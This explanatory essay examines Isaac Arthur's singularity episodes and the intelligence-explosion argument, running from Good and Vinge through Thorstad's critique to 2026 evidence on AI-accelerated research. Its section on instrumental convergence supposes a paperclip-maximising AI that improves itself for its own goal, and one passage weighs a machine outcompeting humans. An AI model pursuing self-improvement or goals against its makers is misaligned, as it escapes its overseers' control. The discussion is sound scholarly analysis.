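# Isaac Arthur's "Technological Singularity" episode and its case on runaway machine intelligence

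## The episode and the idea it examines

*Technological Singularity*, released on 8 September 2016, is an episode of Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, a YouTube channel about science and the far future. A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast that people before it cannot predict what follows. Most people who expect one think it will come from computers. They expect machines to improve until they are better than their makers at making machines, at which point the process becomes self-accelerating. In the episode's official description, the idea is "an accelerated rush in processing speed improvements culminating in a super-mind", and Arthur's stated aim is to examine it and "some misconceptions about it".

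Arthur earned a physics degree at Kent State University, served seven years in the US Army, including a deployment to Iraq, and started the channel in 2014. It now has more than 800 long episodes and more than a million subscribers, according to the biography page of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur. Since 2023 he has also been president of the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement. The National Space Society's *Isaac Arthur Biography* describes a show about how advanced civilisations might behave "under the understood laws of science", so he approaches ideas like the singularity through physics and engineering.

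The episode's audio file is labeled EC06. The file for the previous month's episode, *Consciousness and Identity* (2016), is labeled EC05, and the channel billed that episode as the fifth in Existential Crisis, a series on subjects such as life extension and the simulation hypothesis (the idea that our world is a computer simulation). Arthur had already covered related topics twice that year. TheTVDB's *All Seasons* lists a May episode on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human bodies and minds through technology, with singularities among its topics. It also lists a June episode partly about superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The channel returned to the subject in *After the Singularity* (2025).

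### Von Neumann's remark and Good's mechanism

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Its best-known early use for technology is in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) about a friend who had helped found game theory and electronic computing and had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology and of changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

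Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence, though it gives them little support. Ulam was paraphrasing, and did not make clear which of the two men came up with the word. The remark describes accelerating change and a point past which life would no longer be familiar, but it gives no mechanism and doesn't mention machines cleverer than people. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the talk may have been about what rapid change does to a civilisation.

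I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Much of the paper is a theory of how brains work, because Good expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" and believed its designers would need to understand thought better than anyone then did. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

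The passage that made the paper famous is only a few sentences long. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as the basic argument of the whole subject, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes it at length. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
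2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and would design better machines in their turn.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

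The argument holds only if somebody builds the first machine. Good thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date.

Given the definition, step 3 is hard to deny. The first turn of the loop also looks sound. If people designed the machine, and it is a much better designer than people, it should be able to improve on their work unless they happened to find the best possible design. Good left step 4 for the reader to fill in, and the explosion depends on it. Suppose each machine improves on the last by a smaller amount, gaining ten points on some scale of ability, then five, then two and a half, and so on. Improvement never stops, but the total never passes twenty points. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, only the limits of physics cap the total. Good wrote that the explosion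 would follow "unquestionably", but his steps don't establish which of these two patterns would occur. Critics who expect diminishing returns (less improvement from each further unit of effort) have challenged the argument on this point.

The loop is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems carry out the next round. Chalmers notes that the explosion is also often called "the singularity", which causes some of the confusion over the word. The singularity attributed to von Neumann did not depend on such a loop.

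### Vinge's horizon

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He had used the word "singularity" in a 1983 article. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, begins with the forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

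Vinge thought that Good was right about the runaway but had avoided facing its consequences. A machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Its arrival would also be the point at which "our old models must be discarded". Writers who try to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", a difficulty Vinge knew from his own writing. A novelist can describe a faster spaceship, but has no obvious way to describe the plans of a character much cleverer than the novelist.

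He expected speed as well as strangeness because of an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which acts on real bodies over generations. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests far faster still would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals. The analogy is suggestive, but it leaves out questions that thinking alone cannot settle, such as the result of an experiment nobody has done.

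Vinge listed four routes to the event, not all of which depend on artificial intelligence. Someone might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He grouped the network and interface routes as intelligence amplification and suspected that they would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest part, human intelligence, has already evolved.

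Vinge was unusually specific about timing. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has about four years left.

Vinge was less certain in the middle of the essay than at its opening. He allowed that the singularity might never happen, in which case hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would have failed to automate the design work that further progress needed. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up". He rejected the possibility that people might choose to stop. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first.

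### Moore's law and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge based his window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, a trend usually called Moore's law. The law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, published the first version in 1965, the year of Good's paper. At that two-year rate, the count grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty. Moore's law describes what engineers have achieved, and no law of nature guarantees it. It is also not strictly about speed. The rise in clock rates, the number of steps a processor takes each second, slowed in the 2000s because chips could not shed the heat, while transistor counts kept rising. Moore himself doubted that a singularity was coming.

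Turning such a trend into a date for machine intelligence also requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, and nobody in 1993 had a firm one. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, so the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes around 2012, inside Vinge's window, and the larger one around 2058, decades after it. Most of the participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Even then, someone would still have to write the software, which Vinge expected to involve "lots of false starts".

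Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, centred his case on the trend itself. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological change speeds up exponentially because each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. He treats Moore's law as part of a longer curve that began with older kinds of computing machine, before the integrated circuit. He argues that when one technology nears its limits, another takes over and the curve continues. From this curve he predicted human-level AI in about 2029 and the singularity in 2045, defining the singularity as the time when machine intelligence would greatly exceed all human brainpower combined. He reaffirmed both dates in a 2017 interview and kept them in the book's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

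An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity. It doubles at fixed intervals but stays finite at every date. The year 2045 comes from comparing the curve with a separate estimate of total human brainpower, so an error in that estimate changes the date.

To reach infinity at a definite time the doublings themselves have to come faster and faster, which is what happens if the machines do the research. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years. With speed starting at 1 and *t* in years, the curve through these points is

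speed = 1 / (1 − *t*/4),

which gives 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and has no finite value at four. This is hyperbolic growth: the doubling times keep shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real computer could follow it to the end, since physics limits how fast a machine can run, and the sum also assumes that each doubling costs the same amount of thought as the last and that nothing in the process has to wait for a factory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out a version of it in 1996 and forecast a singularity for 2021.

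### Three claims under one word

Yudkowsky later complained that people were mixing up several different ideas. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, he distinguished three of them.

Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change is that technological progress helps produce further progress and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change to expect. Good's intelligence explosion is a loop in which smarter machines design still smarter ones. Vinge's event horizon is the idea that minds better than ours will make a future we cannot foresee. Yudkowsky described a modest and a strong form of each idea. He thought the modest forms support one another but the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, a strict event horizon rules out any forecast that extends Moore's law smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of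 machines smarter than people. The same forecast is too slow for a strict intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up once machines are doing the inventing.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, followed by sixteen more years of progress before the singularity. That gap is odd under Good's argument, because machines as good as human engineers should start to speed up progress beyond the existing trend. Anyone who accepts both dates has to assume either that the trend already includes the machines' help or that their help is small.

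In practice, too, either claim can be true without the other. Moore's law ran for decades without an intelligence explosion, while people designed the chips with the help of software. And if hardware had stopped improving in 1993 and a programmer had later discovered how to write software able to redesign itself, Good's loop could still have started.

Yudkowsky illustrates the horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play chess at its level to predict its moves. But Deep Blue never designed a better version of itself, so a machine can be unpredictable in this way without runaway self-improvement. And people who could not predict its moves could still make a fair guess about who would win. An intelligence explosion might likewise leave some large facts about the future predictable, even if the details were not.

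The official description of Arthur's episode joins two of these ideas in one phrase, which starts with faster processing and ends with a super-mind. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and a mind that is better in kind "strongly superhuman", and he doubted that speed alone leads from one to the other. He suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. A fast human-level mind has an advantage over the dog's because it can work on the design of minds, but the result then depends on how much the extra thinking time improves the design, which is step 4 of Good's argument again.

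## What Arthur argues, from 2016 to his later episodes

No transcript of the 2016 episode has been found. The two-sentence description from Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur links the super-mind to processing speed but doesn't identify the misconceptions Arthur had in mind.

That was a common way to put the idea. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* also describes Vinge's singularity in terms of gains in processing power. Good's argument depends instead on a machine's skill at design, which may or may not improve with a faster processor.

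### Speed and design skill

Suppose a designer has to settle *n* yes-or-no questions about a new chip, and can find the best design only by trying all 2ⁿ combinations. A computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more questions in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A computer a million times faster can handle about twenty more. With a hundred questions there are about 10³⁰ designs, too many to try with any plausible speed-up. Engineers manage because they know which options to ignore. That knowledge is a large part of what makes someone a good designer, and a faster processor does not provide it.

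Chess programs show the difference. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. It searched about ten thousand times more slowly than Deep Blue and still played at grandmaster level. Its programmers had found better ways to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions.

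The best defense of the speed-based definition is that fast computers helped them do it. Chess programmers test a change by having the new version play many games against the old one, and a faster machine gets through more tests. In machine learning, the link between speed and ability is more direct. A neural network acquires its skill through training, which takes an enormous amount of computation, so its developers can turn extra processing into extra ability without knowing in advance what the network will learn. A definition based on processing speed is therefore less naive than the chip example suggests, but it leaves out how much ability each extra unit of processing adds.

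It also leaves out the parts of design that don't involve thinking. Suppose a new chip takes nine months to design and a factory takes another month to make it. If the designers think a thousand times faster, the design takes under seven hours, but the factory still takes a month, so the whole project is only about ten times faster. A better designer might reduce the waiting by needing fewer trial chips, but one who only thinks faster would first have to work out how to do that.

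A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a broader complaint about arguing from computing power. Computing had improved about ten-billion-fold without making people ten billion times happier. People want computing for other things, such as health, and the post argues that turning computing power into those things brings sharply diminishing returns. Each doubling helps researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments a little better, so health improves more like a savings account than like Moore's law.

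This is a good argument against reading social change straight off a hardware curve. It is weaker against Good. His loop does not need computing to produce health or happiness at a steady rate. It needs computing to produce better computers and better software, and returns there could be quite different. (A savings account also grows exponentially, if slowly.)

### A ceiling and the climb towards it

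In *Technological Stagnation*, an April 2020 episode, Arthur argues that technology must eventually level off, because the laws of nature are presumably finite and a civilisation that has discovered everything can't make any more breakthroughs.

The argument from finite laws to finite technology needs more support. A short list of physical laws could allow an enormous number of inventions, just as chess players keep finding new games under rules that fit on a page. But physics does limit how well any invention can perform a given task. No signal can travel faster than light, and no heat engine can exceed the maximum efficiency that its temperatures allow. If Arthur's conclusion is that every particular measure of performance must eventually level off, these limits support it better than the number of laws does.

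These limits may be very high, however. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A conventional computer running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Estimates of the brain's own computing vary widely, but a middling one is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, a computer at Landauer's limit could do about seven thousand times as much on the same power. A machine could also use far more than 20 watts, as a large data centre draws millions of times more.

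Even if growth must eventually hit a ceiling, we can also infer very little from that about how fast it will be. In the earlier example, computers do the research on faster computers, and speed follows 1 / (1 − *t*/4), which has no finite value at four years. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting speed, the machines reach it after 3.996 years, about a day and a half before the formula breaks down. Until then, the ceiling makes no difference. If the ceiling is only ten times the starting speed, they reach it after 3.6 years.

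Real limits usually take effect gradually, so they are hard to see coming. Suppose a technology doubles every year at first but follows a standard S-shaped curve that levels off at a million times its starting level. After ten years it has grown 1,023-fold. Without a ceiling it would have grown 1,024-fold, a difference no engineer would notice. After twenty years it is at about half its maximum and slowing sharply. Rapid progress can therefore continue for years even when there is a limit, and a long run of it doesn't rule one out.

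Some people who take a runaway seriously already expect it to level off. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that a runaway in AI software, if it happened, would improve the software a hundredfold to a thousandfold and then slow down. The post itself argues that such a runaway is possible but not inevitable. An improvement of that size would fit Arthur's claim about levelling off, but it could still leave people facing minds whose plans they could not follow.

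The stagnation argument does refute the idea that technology could improve forever. To count against an intelligence explosion, it would also need the premise that the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than researchers' abilities, well before discoveries run out. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives a version of that premise, that inventors make the easy improvements first. This could be true even if the supply of discoveries were infinite, because it concerns how difficulty increases.

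### Minds that nobody set out to build

Arthur returned to the singularity by name in *Is a Technological Singularity Inevitable?*, which dates from between early 2021 and mid-2023, judging by its place in the channel's listings. As in 2016, he opens the description with the accelerating improvement of computers "for generations now". But here the improvement leads to "fears of some emergent super intelligent computer mind", whereas in 2016 he described an idea that had captivated people.

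"Emergent" suggests a mind that appears without anyone having designed it. That is closer to Vinge's network that might "wake up" than to Good's machines, which a capable designer builds. The two ideas need different evidence. Expecting an emergent mind means believing that enough computing, suitably connected, will start to think by itself. Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at a particular kind of engineering, whether or not anything wakes up.

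A further episode, apparently later than 2025's *After the Singularity*, addresses the same worry about everyday gadgets. In the description, Isaac Arthur allows that AI might one day reshape the world, but says "your toaster isn't about to start a technological Singularity" and that such gadgets won't turn into godlike machines.

Arthur's conclusion about toasters is plainly right on Good's premise. A toaster's controller times the heating and perhaps reads a sensor. It cannot design a toaster, let alone a better controller, so the loop cannot start. The conclusion is less secure under the definition in Arthur's own 2016 description, which is about processing speed, because a billion networked gadgets add up to a great deal of processing. To rule them out, one has to add that the machines must also be running something able to do design work.

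There are two complications. First, a gadget such as a toaster could seem very clever if it were a terminal for a large AI system in a data centre, but then the system in the data centre is the one that might improve itself. Second, the developers of neural networks do not program in each ability, and have sometimes been surprised by what a trained network could do. Abilities can emerge in that sense, but they have done so in systems that people deliberately trained at great expense, which is very different from a kitchen appliance becoming intelligent by accident.

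A machine able to improve itself would also need a reason to do it. Good assumed it would have one, perhaps because he pictured people giving the instructions. Arthur's episode *The Paperclip Maximizer* is about an AI so single-minded about its job that it might turn the whole universe into paperclips. He presents it as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Greater intelligence is useful both for making paperclips and for curing diseases, so a machine with almost any goal would have some reason to make itself smarter.

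The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. If a paperclip maximizer can't be sure that a cleverer successor would also maximize paperclips, building one puts its goal at risk. It might hold back, at least until it had solved the problem its own makers failed to solve, which is how to give a machine the intended goal. This obstacle would disappear if people ordered the machine to design its successor and it obeyed.

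### *After the Singularity*

By August 2025 the wording had changed again. The description of *After the Singularity* is about what happens "after intelligence explodes beyond human comprehension", and it no longer mentions processing speed. The new phrase combines Good's explosion with Vinge's horizon. It better describes what most writers on the subject fear or hope for, but a changed blurb is weak evidence that Arthur had changed his mind about the mechanism.

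According to the chapter list from Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur, Arthur begins the episode's main discussion with about five minutes on whether the singularity is inevitable, under the heading "The Case for Limits and Roadblocks". He then spends about a minute on each of four outcomes, which he calls the AI Utopia, Digital Heaven, the AI Wasteland and the Hybrid Civilization. In a longer chapter, he considers whether humanity might resist, adapt or surrender. Later, he spends about four minutes on "why even godlike minds might struggle".

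Arthur describes two kinds of limits. Obstacles on the way to superintelligence, such as a power shortage or a software problem nobody can solve, would delay or prevent the singularity. Limits on what a superintelligence could do once it existed would only make the singularity's results less extreme, so someone could accept them and still expect runaway machine intelligence within a few years.

Weather forecasting illustrates the second kind. Small measurement errors grow over the course of the forecast. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by ten doublings, or about twenty days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by about forty. The real gain would be smaller, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty wherever small causes have large effects,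 even if it reasoned better than we do.

This is some comfort to people who fear a godlike mind, since one that can't forecast next year's weather is less than godlike. It is less comforting to people who fear a machine that outcompetes humans in a conflict or a market. Humans can't forecast the weather either, and the machine would only have to do better than its rivals. Limits that apply to every mind protect the weaker side only where they also keep the stronger side from getting far ahead.

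The episode has a chapter near the end on "the Fermi Paradox and the Silent Singularity". The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that nobody has found any sign of another civilisation, although the galaxy is old and has a great many planets. This matters to the singularity because a machine intelligence that tried to spread would have had plenty of time. The galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so probes moving at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, about a thousandth of its age. If building computers commonly led to runaway intelligence, and if that intelligence usually expanded, we might expect to see it. Its absence could mean that runaways don't happen, or that they happen quietly. It could equally mean that hardly any planet produces anyone to build the first computer, in which case we couldn't infer from an empty sky what computers will do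 here.

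## Tests of the runaway argument up to 2026

Good's loop runs away only if the rounds of improvement keep coming faster, and a short equation makes that condition exact. Let *I* be the capability of the machines doing the research, and suppose that it grows as

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ,

where *c* sets the initial pace and *k* measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further growth. The time it takes to get from *I* to 2*I* is then proportional to *I*¹⁻ᵏ, so each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

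| *k* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 23 years | 75 years |

At *k* = 1.5 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit within about 3.4 years. At *k* = 1 capability doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. At *k* = 0.5 capability keeps growing, but the tenth doubling alone takes about 23 years. Physical limits would stop real growth in every case, and *k* affects how soon.

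The value of *k* depends on how much a doubling of capability raises the machines' research output and how much more work the next doubling takes. If output rises by the larger factor, the doublings speed up. In the earlier example of computers that research faster computers, output doubled each time while the work stayed the same, so *k* was 2. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra output and *k* would be 1.

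### Cegłowski's six premises

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the runaway argument in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, about seven weeks after Arthur's episode came out. He was answering a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The text of the talk, *Superintelligence* (2016) on the site Idle Words, reduces Bostrom's case to six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so engineers could in principle reproduce what it does.
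3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps them at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work, and redesign itself, at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski thinks most people will accept the first two easily. Much of his talk is about what a superintelligence could do to people, which has no bearing on whether a runaway would happen. For example, he says that even the physicist Stephen Hawking couldn't talk an unwilling cat into a carrier. His other objections do bear on the runaway. One is that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to show that it is a quantity one can maximise. The growth equation has the same weakness, since it needs a number for *I*.

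He argues against self-improvement by comparing it to brain surgery. He can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived. A trained neural network may be as interconnected as a brain, and he sees no way to improve one "short of retraining on even more data".

Developers, however, improve their systems by retraining. They change the data, the code or the training method and then train a new network, and an AI system can work on all of those without operating on itself. The objection is stronger against the fifth premise, because training takes time. *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (gw, 2026), says outside estimates for the largest training runs are usually three to four months. If every new generation needs a three-month run, there can be only four generations a year, however fast the machines think.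 If each generation doubled capability, capability would grow sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast, but *k* would stay at 1.

Cegłowski also doubts that any intelligent agent will seek to improve itself. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. This example counts against the claim that intelligence brings such a drive, but not against a loop in which people assign the machines the research.

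### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants much that Cegłowski disputes. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. But he argues that no one has given good reason to expect growth to stay exponential or hyperbolic until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Rapid growth often slows. For example, a 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

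His evidence that ideas get harder to find comes partly from medicine. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. For computer chips, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued to hold because companies put vastly more people and money into chip research.

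In the growth equation, the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, the loop would have sped up as long as each doubling of the transistor count raised their research output by more than 14 per cent. If their output had doubled each time, *k* would have been about 1.8.

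Thorstad would reply that research ability doesn't rise in step with hardware. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount to research ability, the percentage gain shrinks every time until it drops below 14 per cent and the loop slows down.

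This is the strongest part of the paper, although whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Thompson measures chess and Go by Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Equal gains in Elo therefore multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale measures how much better a machine has become at designing machines. Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity to produce a measure on which intelligence grows exponentially, and then to meet the much harder demand of explaining why intelligence in that sense should bring a matching ability to design intelligent systems.

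Thorstad disputes Chalmers's claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Turing, whose fairly small advantage in intelligence over an average person allowed him to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at this kind of design. He adds that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. That seems right, and it means that evidence of *k* above 1 at one time doesn't guarantee that *k* will be above 1 later.

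Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks, slow steps that hold up a whole process, like the month of manufacturing in the earlier chip example. Some bottlenecks come from physical constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints limit hardware more than software, so a runaway that needed only better programs could make some progress before reaching them.

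### Whether a short runaway would be enough

Thorstad attacks a very ambitious hypothesis. Chalmers has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. One reply is that a runaway could transform the world well before producing such a machine. Ten doublings amount to a thousandfold increase, and with *k* at 1.5 they take 3.3 years. If *k* then dropped below 1 at the eleventh doubling, it would hardly matter. Davidson estimates that AI software might improve a hundredfold to a thousandfold before slowing down, which would be a runaway of about this size.

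Thorstad leaves some room for this reply, allowing that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". But Thompson's results suggest that a thousandfold improvement in software efficiency could produce a far smaller gain in ability. The reply needs some account of what the extra efficiency would achieve.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a weaker claim than the runaway argument. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments working at their normal pace would then have to handle developments such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy in quick succession.

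Fitting a century of progress into a decade is a tenfold speed-up, and it doesn't require *k* above 1. A single large jump in the number of capable researchers, followed by steady progress, would be enough. Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth therefore mostly don't apply to this version, but his argument about bottlenecks applies directly. If a tenth of research time goes on experiments and construction that machines can't speed up, even infinitely fast thinkers could achieve at most a tenfold speed-up.

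### The speed-up at Anthropic

By 2026 AI agents were doing enough of the work at AI companies for outsiders to look for the self-improvement loop in practice. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

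METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

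The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the 80 per cent figure.

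On Thorstad's central worry, METR's answer so far is negative. It saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, in the summary that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Another of Anthropic's figures hints at a bottleneck all the same. Its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, a number that METR's Thomas Kwa analyses in a July entry in the organisation's *Notes*. Eight times the code and twice the progress is what one would expect if a little over half of the work went eight times faster and the rest didn't speed up at all. In that case even instant coding would raise the total only to about 2.3 times the old pace, until agents took over the other tasks too. (Some of the extra code may also be worth less.)

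In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the doubling. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-time gain, about a year later.

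Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. It finds that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. If the explanation is a late gain from reasoning training, Anthropic should stay at its new pace, whereas a loop should make its pace keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

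### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

A second piece of evidence concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers measure it on text kept out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not capture anything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning.

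On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own loss figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting the next token is key to understanding the advance of AI. A Chinese report, Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the level at which models began to produce new mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

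*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss on code the company had held back for testing, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss normally falls as a power of the computing used, so each tenfold increase in computing brings a smaller drop than the last, and a steepening curve needs an explanation.

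OpenAI gives AI some of the credit for the fall in loss. Huxiu reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining, and that the success rate of agents working alone on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. None of this measures how much of the fall in loss came from research done by AI. METR's 80 per cent figure concerns Anthropic and can't be applied to OpenAI's curve.

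METR left out a more ordinary explanation, which gw thinks was a mistake. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research in a model released around March 2026, and scaled up quickly from there. The slow period before the bend would then be as unusual as the fast one after it. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, which is twice the old rate instead of seven times.

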